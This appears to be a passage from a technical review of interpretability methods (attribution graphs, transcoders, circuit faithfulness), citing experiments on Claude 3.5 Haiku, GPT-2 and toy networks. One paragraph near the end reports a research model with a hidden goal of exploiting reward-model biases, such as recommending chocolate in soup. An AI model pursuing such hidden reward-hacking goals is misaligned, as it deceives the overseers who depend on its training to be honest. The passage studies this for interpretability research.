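The small models do show some of the same mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B, given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", first activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". The graph also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin that skip the state, and the answer alone would not reveal that the model uses both routes.

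Training a transcoder remains the main obstacle. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present a library that handles every step from training to viewing the graphs. They trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens in 17 hours, using eight H100 graphics processors. Compression reduced the storage needed for the recorded activations from about 20 terabytes to around 4. Their graphs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B have a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. Both scores are higher than those in the "telephone" example, but the models and prompts are different, so this doesn't show that their transcoders are better.

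*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1, a model that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it over several steps. FLUX.1 processes text and image separately but passes information between them through attention, so the paper trained one transcoder per layer for text and another for image. The transcoders also needed the current step as an input. Without it, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

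Each of their graphs explains why one feature had its value at one position and one step, not a whole image. Building a graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100. A typical graph has about 10,000 nodes because the same feature appears at many positions in the image. Summing over positions reduces this to roughly 1,000 nodes, but effects with opposite signs can then cancel out.

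Mazur and colleagues tested some of the graphs by changing features while the model generated an image, then asking people to label the results without knowing which images were altered. One test used objects that the model tends to draw in their usual colour even when the prompt asks for another. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing only the feature that the graph explains, and ruined the object less often than changing features that were merely active at the same time. This is better evidence than a plausible diagram because it compares the graph with simpler ways of choosing features.

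### Graphs of the model's own neurons

Additive edges do not require a transcoder. Arora and colleagues keep the original neurons and apply the RelP rules described earlier. These rules also freeze part of the nonlinear function inside each MLP, so the remaining calculation is linear.

Each neuron's value is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input, so multiplying each number by its gradient counts the value twice. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the value is 6, but each number's contribution is also 6, for a total of 12. Arora and colleagues therefore halve the gradient wherever two such numbers are multiplied, so that the contributions add up to 6.

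Building the graph from the MLP's own neurons avoids training a replacement and removes the error nodes, because the neurons reproduce the MLP exactly. Arora and colleagues repeated Anthropic's experiment with cities, states and capitals, which had used a cross-layer transcoder. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found small groups of neurons for single steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons.

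Ameisen and colleagues had come to a less favourable conclusion about neurons. They set all neurons below an activation threshold to zero and compared the rest with transcoder features. Both kinds of transcoder did much better on reconstruction, sparsity and automated ratings of interpretability. These results don't necessarily conflict with Arora and colleagues' findings. A few hundred neurons may be enough to control one grammatical choice, while reproducing everything an MLP does on ordinary text takes far more. Arora and colleagues also choose neurons by their effect on the answer, whereas an activation threshold can remove a weakly active neuron that affects it. Arora and colleagues' comparison is closer to what a researcher studying a single query needs, but the graph is useful only if the researcher can interpret its neurons.

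### A surrogate or the model itself

The choice between a transcoder and the original components depends partly on how many prompts one wants to explain. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much text, they estimate 3,844 hours. Wu and Barez's Best-of-N search needs no training and took about 132 seconds per astronomy question. On similar hardware, 210 hours would allow about 5,700 such searches. People had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia when Lindsey and colleagues published their report, so the training can be worthwhile for a popular model, but not for one that somebody wants to check once.

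The surrogate can also be far larger than the model it explains. Draye and colleagues' transcoder has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, and each encoder or decoder vector has 2,048 entries. Its encoders have about 2 billion parameters and its decoders about 18 billion, while the model it explains has just over 1 billion. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features would have about 4 billion. Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally still do better, though not dramatically, when both kinds have a similar number of parameters.

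The extra work mainly provides named intermediate steps. A query circuit for the Dallas prompt might contain an edge from one MLP to another, but discovering that the first had something to do with Texas would take further analysis. An attribution graph also needs no corrupted query. Its edges measure what a feature adds compared with being inactive, so the explanation doesn't depend on which cue the experimenter removed.

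Without a contrast, however, the graph includes features that would be active on any similar prompt, such as "this is a math problem" in the addition example, just as information flow routes include generic heads. Ameisen and colleagues leave many of these features out of their diagrams by hand. They deliberately don't measure whether the remaining nodes are sufficient for the answer, because they know some of the omitted ones are necessary.

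The query circuit has a clear advantage here because its nodes are real parts of the model, and it could fail to reproduce the answer when everything else is corrupted. The local replacement model matches the output by construction, so the match doesn't test it. Error nodes show where the transcoder's output differs from the original model's, but they don't show whether the transcoder reaches the right values by different steps.

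The training objective could produce such steps. Researchers at Goodfire traced how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features were active only for years ending close to 11. Earlier work, which studied the model's own components, had found a much broader mechanism. According to Lindsey and colleagues, this difference is probably because training rewards a transcoder for using a few very specific features. The graph may therefore describe a set of special cases when the model actually uses a more general rule. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the same features in the original model.

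## Whether the subgraph shows the mechanism the model uses

An explanation can reproduce the model's answer without correctly describing the steps the model used. Suppose a network receives the numbers 2 and 2 and outputs 4. It might have added them, multiplied them, or used a unit that outputs 4 when both inputs are 2 and does nothing otherwise. A graph of any of these procedures would have perfect output faithfulness on this query.

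When both inputs are 2, adding them, multiplying them and looking up the answer all give 4, so the output alone can't distinguish these mechanisms. If the first input becomes 3, adding gives 5, multiplying gives 6 and the lookup gives 0. A graph is mechanistically faithful to the extent that it responds to such changes, including changes to values inside the network, in the same way as the model. Testing this matters most for attribution graphs, because the local replacement model matches the original model's output by construction.

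### How a transcoder can learn a lookup

Transcoder training rewards accurate outputs and few active features. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows that this combination can produce a transcoder that uses a lookup where the original network does not. Olah asks readers to treat this informal note like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

The original network takes a vector and returns the absolute value of each entry, using two neurons per entry:

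$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU keeps positive entries and turns negative ones into zero, and no entry affects another. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned units that do almost exactly this.

Olah then made a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly. When it made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder gained a feature of this form:

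$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The feature adds up the first three entries and, if the total is high enough, outputs a multiple of $p$. The transcoder's separate features for those three entries also shifted, so they were no longer active on $p$. Training favors this lookup because it handles $p$ with one active feature instead of three.

To see what goes wrong, take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and look only at the first three entries:

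| Input | Original network | Lookup feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

An attribution graph for $p$ would show each output depending on all three inputs, when in the original it depends on only one. (The table exaggerates the error a little. In a trained transcoder, the other features would probably become active again as the input moved away from $p$.)

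In these experiments, the lookup appeared when how often the input was repeated, multiplied by how strongly training penalised active features, was high enough. Ordinary training text has many repeated passages, so the same kind of lookup could easily appear in a language model's transcoder. But language models also memorise some passages, and a faithful transcoder should have lookup features for those. The graph alone doesn't show whether the model does the lookup or the transcoder introduced it. The transcoder may have introduced the lookup in the case of GPT-2's very specific year features, described in the previous section.

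Olah also tried to fix this with Jacobian matching. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $p$, the original's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere for these three entries, whereas the lookup's has ones everywhere. Penalising the difference during training removed the lookup, although some of the remaining features were still slightly off. It is less clear what to match in a language model. If an MLP's neurons each serve several features, its Jacobian includes side effects of that sharing, which a good transcoder should probably ignore.

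A transcoder can diverge only so far from the model's mechanism, because it has to reproduce the MLP's output at every layer. Olah points out that two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom than this comparison suggests, because a feature in layer 1 can directly supply part of the MLP output in layer 10.

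### Copenhagen and Denmark

That freedom can hide mutual reinforcement between features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph omits this.

A simpler case shows how the cross-layer graph can represent a different process from the one the model uses. Suppose layer 1 of a model adds one unit of a Copenhagen signal to the residual stream, and layer 2 reads the signal and adds the same amount again, for a total of 2. A cross-layer feature in layer 1 can reach the same total by writing one unit to each layer's output. If an experimenter erases the signal between the two layers, the original model ends with 0 because layer 2 has no signal to read, but the replacement ends with 1 because its feature has already determined what layer 2 will add.

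Ameisen and colleagues accept this risk partly because a reader can't trace a long chain back past a link for which the transcoder lacks a feature. The per-layer graph also comes from a trained substitute, so it can't show whether the original model has the mutual reinforcement. A better test would be to suppress the Denmark signal in the middle layers of the original model and see whether the Copenhagen signal weakens afterwards.

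### Perturbing the model and its replacement

Ameisen and colleagues ran broader tests of this sort, beginning with the influence score, which adds up all the routes from a feature to the output. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the original model and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. So the indirect routes in the graph contain useful information about the original model.

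They then tested the connections between features by ablating each feature and recording the change in every later feature, relative to the later feature's original activation. Over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between this change and the ablated feature's influence on the later one in the graph was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so 1 would mean that the graph ranks all the pairs in the same order as the ablations do. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or a large effect but no influence.

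This is good evidence that the graphs aren't arbitrary, but part of the agreement is built into the experiment. The original model has no transcoder features, so the experimenter suppresses feature A by changing what the MLPs add to the residual stream, and measures feature B by applying B's encoder vector to the resulting stream. If A feeds B directly and the attention patterns are fixed, the drop in B comes mostly from multiplying fixed vectors. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such an experiment is "nearly forced" to confirm a direct edge. The real test is indirect effects, where suppressing A weakens B, which then weakens C and finally the output. The figure of 0.72 includes both direct and indirect connections, so we can't tell how well the graph predicts the indirect ones alone.

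A ranking also says little about size. If every predicted effect were ten times too large, the Spearman correlation could still be 1.

The strictest test compared the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both at one token position, with attention patterns frozen in both. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations, which left one vector for the change in the original and another for the change in the replacement. They tried three kinds of change:

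- altering an earlier feature, which they consider the most realistic
- adding a random vector to the residual stream
- adding a feature's encoder vector, the direction to which that feature responds most strongly

One layer after the change, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is measured relative to the squared length of the original's change, as is usual, a vector at that angle has an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever its length. Nearly all the error at this layer would then come from the direction of the change rather than its size.

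The discrepancies compound in later layers. The direction of the effect becomes less accurate gradually, but Ameisen and colleagues describe the error in its size as potentially catastrophic. They suspect that layer normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream vector also increases the number by which the next component divides it, which limits the effect. The local replacement model freezes that number, so it lacks this limit.

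Larger transcoders did worse on size and slightly worse on direction, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately. Olah's toy model suggests this may be because more features leave more room for lookups, but nobody has shown that this is the cause. Per-layer transcoders got roughly the same cosine similarities as cross-layer ones. They started with a smaller squared error, but the errors of the largest ones grew slightly faster. Per-layer transcoders therefore had no clear advantage, which suggests that skipping steps, as in the Copenhagen graph, isn't the main source of unfaithfulness. These results are averages, so they don't show what happens on the Copenhagen prompt.

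A path that crosses two or three layers is therefore much better supported than one that crosses ten. Ameisen and colleagues similarly conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even with a better transcoder, more than one explanation may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations for networks so small that they could try nearly every explanation.

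The main example is a network trained to compute exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. A network can build exclusive or from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". An explanation should identify which method the network uses and which neurons carry it out.

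Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 gave the right answer on all the validation data. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such that each neuron's values fitted its gate and the gates feeding into it. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per subnetwork, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive or and searching for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values of each. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to map them onto the network. I find this result more troubling than the 85 circuits because a circuit can match an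 output by luck, while these matches held under every intervention in the test.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations the circuit search found rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the densest circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits by searching only the last few layers.

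These counts probably overstate the disagreement, because a working circuit usually still works with an extra neuron that does nothing, and the search would count the two versions separately. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one. Some of the variety may also be real, since GPT-2 has both name movers and backup heads, and a circuit built from either would describe something the model can do.

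The circuits in the experiments were for a whole function. At least as many circuits qualify for a single query, because any circuit that is right on every input is also right on that one. But a researcher studying a language model normally compares the sizes of the logits as well as the answer, which rules out some circuits. It isn't known which effect is larger in a real model.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a model could use any explanation that works. But someone investigating why a model gave a harmful answer wants to know what happened, and two incompatible explanations would be of little help.

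### Explaining the substitute

The philosophical objection to attribution graphs is that they explain a replacement model instead of the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues roughly that the graph describes the original only if the replacement is faithful to it. Comparing outputs can't distinguish between two mechanisms that always produce the same output, so a replacement that matched the original's outputs would pass this test even if its readable parts corresponded to nothing in the original. The paper compares this to research on model organisms in biology, where a result from a mouse applies to humans only if the two are similar in the relevant way.

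This objection is a little unfair to current practice. Transcoder training also compares values inside the model, at every layer, and Ameisen and colleagues say that matching activations does not guarantee matching mechanisms. But adding more tests doesn't fully answer the objection. A perturbation test still compares behaviour, though under more conditions, and different mechanisms can agree under those conditions too, as the two algorithms for exclusive or do.

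The best evidence that the subgraph shows the model's mechanism comes from intervening in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and added California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". They used the replacement model only to choose what to change, and the original model produced the new answer. If the graph had been badly wrong about the role of the Texas features, the swap probably wouldn't have worked.

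Šekrst and Geld accept this but say it only reduces the problem, because the features still come from the transcoder. That seems right to me. The experiment shows that a direction in the model's activations affects the answer as the graph predicts, but not that this direction is a single unit in the model's computation.

Another reply is that a researcher can test one path without trusting the rest of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names a made-up organisation, and the model completed it with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" and "Analytics" both lead to features for an answer starting with "DA". Suppressing either set of features weakened the "DA" features. This supports that part of the explanation even if the graph is wrong about something else, such as what led the model to write an acronym.

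These experiments are less strict than they might appear, because researchers have a lot of freedom in how they run them. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several related features together and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. They also often push features well below zero. In the acronym example, setting the feature for an "A" in the second position to the negative of its normal value barely changed the output, and they saw an effect only at minus five times that value. They give reasonable explanations, such as that this feature was alone in its group while other groups had several, but an effect that appears only under a very large change is weak evidence about what the feature does at its normal strength.

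A successful intervention also doesn't prove that a feature's label is right. Šekrst and Geld describe an internal state that responds the same way to Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It could represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. Getting "Sacramento" after replacing it with a California feature makes "Texas" the most likely reading, but few features can be tested so neatly.

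A readable label is even weaker evidence without an intervention. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) rank claims about features by strength, from saying that a feature is present to saying that it explains what the network computed. They point out that people may be able to describe a feature well even if the network doesn't use it. They also cite a result that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

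### Subgraphs of the original model

Query circuits avoid the substitute problem because their nodes are the model's own heads and MLPs. A large signal on an edge in the original run is therefore a fact about the model, not a transcoder. But to test a query circuit, the experimenter has to run it with corrupted values on every edge outside the circuit, which can create a combination of values that the model would never produce by itself.

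Suppose two components, $u$ and $v$, both detect the decisive cue in a query. They are both 1 on the original query and both 0 on the corrupted one. A third component detects disagreement between them, $d = \max(u - v, 0)$, and the output is $v + d$. Now keep only the edge from $u$ to $d$ and the edge from $d$ to the output:

| Run | $u$ | $v$ | $d$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
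| Corrupted query | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subgraph alone | 1 | 0 (corrupted value) | 1 | 1 |

The subgraph reproduces the output exactly, so its NDF is 1. But it does so through $d$, which is inactive on both queries. In the original run, the whole output came from $v$, which the subgraph leaves out. The values of $u$ and $v$ in the last row are each normal, but they don't occur together in either full run, and their combination activates $d$.

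This is related to Khakzar and colleagues' finding that pruning can activate neurons that were dead in the full network. Using values from a corrupted query instead of zeros doesn't prevent it. Ranking edges by their scores gives some protection, because the edge from $d$ to the output carries the same value in both runs and so scores zero. A method that searches for any subgraph that reproduces the output lacks this protection.

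Interventions on activations can have the same fault. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a method that searches for meaningful directions in a network can activate "dormant pathways", routes the network doesn't normally use. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a good answer if the goal is control, but it doesn't show that the explanations describe the model's normal computation.

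Making the model simpler doesn't guarantee faithful circuits either. The transformers mentioned earlier, which are trained to have mostly zero weights, have unusually readable circuits. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reproduces the main results but also presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't match what the models compute.

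An experimenter can detect the problem in the table with fairly little compute by running the subgraph and comparing each kept component's value with its value in the full model on the same query. Here $d$ would be 1 instead of 0, which would reveal the problem. The experimenter could then make the same small change to a kept component in both runs and compare the downstream effects, as Ameisen and colleagues did with their replacement model. Some mismatch is inevitable when most of the edges carry corrupted values, so the experimenter would have to decide how much to tolerate. But a query circuit with a high NDF and very different internal values would be hard to defend as an account of how the model reached its answer.

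In Wu and Barez's gender-bias experiment, removing features found in the more faithful circuits had a larger effect on the full model. This is somewhat reassuring because it shows that those circuits contained parts that matter in normal operation, but it doesn't test whether the edges between those parts are right.

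## What the graph of one input leaves out

A graph can leave out the step a reader most wants to see, even when every step it shows is correct. Some gaps come from how researchers compute the graph, and others from what they choose to draw. Researchers can at least partly fix several of these gaps.

### Why a head read from one token and not another

In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the words "Digital" and "Analytics" both lead to the answer "DAG", but "National" has almost no influence on it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affected the attention patterns, which the local replacement model holds fixed. The graph therefore shows what information an attention head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token.

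For some prompts, the graph leaves the only interesting question unanswered. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from features for "Sally" on the earlier token straight to the output, which shows that the model repeated a word from the text but not why it chose that word over the others. Researchers had already worked out how this kind of repetition works in much smaller models, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that their graph is a step backwards in this respect.

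The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The model correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

This is less of a problem for query circuits. Because a head's query and key vectors have their own edges, the circuit can include a component that mattered only because it changed where the head attended. However, the edge doesn't show what that component caused the head to attend to.

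### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part by splitting up the attention scores. A head at the current token gives each token it can read from a score, and the scores determine how it divides its attention. Leaving aside complications such as position, the score is

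$$s = x_{\text{cur}}^\top\, W_{QK}\, x_{\text{prev}}$$

where $x_{\text{cur}}$ and $x_{\text{prev}}$ are the residual streams at the current token and the token being scored, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. If a sparse autoencoder describes each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

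Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of feature $i$ at the current token and feature $j$ at the other token, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' vectors. For example, if the activations are 2 and 3 and the bracketed term is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Listing the largest terms shows which pairs of features made the head attend to the other token. The list can be long, since a hundred active features at each token make 10,000 pairs.

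A researcher also needs to know which attention heads were responsible for an edge in the graph. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge can connect features many layers apart. If each layer has ten heads, a signal can cross it in eleven ways, through one of the heads or past all of them, so six layers allow about 1.8 million routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by putting sparse autoencoder features at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, and the part due to attention is a sum over that layer's heads.

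However, using autoencoders puts the MLPs back between the features, and an edge through an MLP is only a gradient estimate that may not hold for other prompts. Kamath and colleagues also tried two approaches that replace or decompose the attention layers' outputs, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the remedy recovered

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the pairs of features explain both steps of the mechanism. At the first "Sally", certain heads attend to a title in front of a name, here "Aunt", and mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally".

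Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what the second set of heads read at "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The researchers did not trace the effect of word order, which must matter when a text mentions two aunts.

The multiple-choice results also fit a simple account in which some heads tend to read from tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a choice between options. Suppressing these features at option B and adding them at A or C changed the model's answer. The original graph showed none of this mechanism.

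In another case, the explanation depended on which attention heads carried an edge. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. In both cases, features on the word "banana" had strong edges to the features that led to the answer, but the "banana" features did not explain why the answers differed.

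The difference was in the attention heads, with one group carrying the edge for yellow and another carrying the edge for red. A banana feature paired with a yellow feature raised the attention scores of the first group and lowered those of the second, while banana and red did the reverse. To check this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one only in the input to these heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A graph that adds up all the heads in one edge can't show this difference between them, however accurate its features are.

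The same heads responded in the same way to "18+5=23?" and "18+6=23?". The model appeared to use a feature for numbers five apart, which fits 18 and 23 and so matches the 5 in the first equation. Again, it did not seem to work out the sum first.

The method explains scores better than it explains attention. Suppose a head gives three answer options a score of 3 each and so divides its attention equally among them. If two of the scores fall to 1, the third option's share rises from 33% to 79%, although its own score hasn't changed. The cause is at the other two tokens, and Kamath and colleagues compute the pairs for those tokens too, but a person has to look through them to find the important ones. They also don't return to the acronym, so the explanation for "National" is still a hypothesis.

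### Where tracing stops

Even the improved graph for the multiple-choice question doesn't fully explain the answer. The "correct answer" features at 1945 seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war, together with features for the end of the war in the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how information from the question reached the "correct answer" features, because error nodes, which have no incoming edges, obscured the inputs from other tokens.

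Ameisen and colleagues give two main reasons why graphs have error nodes. The transcoder may be too small to have a feature for every concept in the model, and some prompts, such as the scrambled request for malware described earlier, are unlike the transcoder's training text.

A graph can miss a whole subject because of the text used to train the transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders trained only on the kind of text used to pretrain language models had very few features for refusing requests, probably because Claude learned to refuse during later training on conversations. With such a transcoder, much of the mechanism behind a refusal would presumably end up in error nodes.

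When the transcoder has no feature for a step in the model's computation, the graph can also make it look as if that step didn't happen. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the last word of the second line are sometimes active before the model starts writing that line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, the graph doesn't show whether the model didn't plan ahead or planned a word for which the transcoder has no feature.

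Larger transcoders reduce the errors, but with diminishing returns, and a single error node can still keep a reader from tracing the one path that matters. In a later report on several groups' attempts to reproduce the method, Lindsey and colleagues say that in many cases error nodes are too common for anyone to trace the important circuits. The neuron graphs of Arora and colleagues have no error nodes, but a neuron that nobody can interpret leaves the reader with much the same problem.

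### Features that stayed silent

An attribution graph normally includes only active features, since edges out of an inactive feature have a weight of zero. This makes graphs much smaller, because tens of millions of features are inactive on a typical prompt. But sometimes the model gives an answer because a feature that would have prevented it is inactive.

Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar to the model, which responds with an apology instead of an answer. In its graph, features that are active in almost any conversation with a user feed into "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. Declining to answer therefore seems to be the default.

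When the question is about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". The "can't answer" features are inactive or weaker because features for known people and known answers suppress them. Suppose the conversation adds 5 to a "can't answer" feature and the features for Jordan subtract 7. The total is −2, so the feature is inactive and the graph for "Basketball" doesn't include it. A reader would see why the model chose basketball over tennis, but not why it answered at all.

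A researcher who already suspects a particular feature can add it to the graph. Its incoming edges still have weights, which in this example would be the 5 and the −7. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the "can't answer" features and then tested the result. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the sport.

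The same mechanism seems to explain an error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited the "known answer" features, the model eventually declined to answer. A graph of only the active features would show why the model chose this famous deep learning paper, a sensible guess, but not why it guessed instead of declining.

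In these experiments, activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the other effects appeared only when the changes were large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

Refusals probably have a similar gap. Claude refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which form a toxic gas when mixed, but it will advertise either one alone. The graph for the refusal can show features for harmful requests. The graph for an advertisement for bleach alone would leave those features out, even though their being inactive would be part of the explanation.

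It is hard to find the right silent feature without already knowing the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared paired prompts about known and unknown people and looked at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. Ameisen and colleagues expect such comparisons to be important in future work. They also suggest ablating the active features and looking for inactive ones that a single ablation switches on, but they did not test this.

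Edge scores based on a corrupted query have an advantage here because they depend on the difference between the original and corrupted runs. An edge that carries nothing in the original run can still score highly if it carries a strong signal in the corrupted one. With the Jordan question as the original query and the Batkin question as the corrupted one, the parts of the model that normally cause an apology could appear in the circuit. The experimenter still has to think of the right contrast, since a different corruption would leave those parts out.

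### Backups that take over

Some components, such as the backup heads in GPT-2, do little unless another component fails. This is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

Suppose a main head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer and a backup head adds 0.5, for a total of 3.5. If an experimenter disables the main head, the backup's contribution rises to 2.5. The total falls by only 1, so the main head looks much less important than it was. If the experimenter also holds the backup's contribution at 0.5, the total falls by 3.

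Both numbers are correct. The main head supplied 3 in the original run, which is what an attribution graph would show. The smaller number measures how much worse the model would do without that head. The backup is easy to miss with either method, because its contribution of 0.5 may be too small to survive pruning and disabling it alone has little effect.

Claude 3.5 Haiku shows some evidence of self-repair. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change the inputs to between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to stop it repeating the name. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change the inputs to fewer than half as many. They suggest that later heads normally start reading from "Sally" when earlier ones stop, but they leave a proper study to future work. This resembles the earlier result for GPT-2's name movers, but it is indirect evidence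 from one prompt.

Self-repair also affects how to interpret the experiments that support attribution graphs. Researchers often keep attention patterns fixed while they suppress a feature, so other heads can't compensate by attending to different tokens. This is a reasonable way to measure what a path contributed, but it doesn't show that the model would have given a different answer if that path had been missing from the start. Conversely, if the patterns are free to change and suppressing a feature has little effect, the graph may still describe correctly what the feature did.

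Weak paths can also matter more than expected. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model whose hidden goal was to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model said "Chocolate". In the graph, the features for these biases contributed weakly, and ordinary recipe features contributed more. But pushing the bias features below zero changed the answer to "vegetables". When two answers are close, even a small contribution can decide between them. The experiment doesn't quite prove that this happened here, because pushing a feature below zero does more than remove it.

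### What researchers leave out of the diagram

The diagrams in published papers omit much more than the computed graphs do. Lindsey and colleagues say that a large fraction of the active features and edges on a typical prompt are "boring". In the addition problem, for example, some features only make the model more likely to output a number. These features are necessary for the answer, but they don't explain why it is 95 rather than 94.

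The researchers leave most of these features out and group the rest into boxes by hand. They call the diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They choose the labels and groups before they see the results of their interventions, so they can't redraw a box to fit an experiment, but another researcher could still have drawn different boxes.

A medical example shows both the value of such a diagram and how much it omits. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, then asked which other symptom to ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. In the diagram, her pregnancy and symptoms activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions. The preeclampsia features then activate features for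 other symptoms of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

Preeclampsia was an important step, but the full graph also contains many other features for medical concepts and symptoms, some of them apparently less relevant to the diagnosis. The diagram doesn't show how much the answer depends on those other features, and a reader would need to know this to judge whether the model reached its answer for good medical reasons.

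Ameisen and colleagues don't measure whether the drawn parts are sufficient for the answer, but I think they could. One could test a diagram of 36 + 59 by replacing the values of all the omitted features with their values from a run on another addition problem. Omitted features that are active on addition problems in general would have about the same values in both runs, so the replacement would barely change them. If the drawn features determined the number, the answer should still be 95.

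### About one prompt in four

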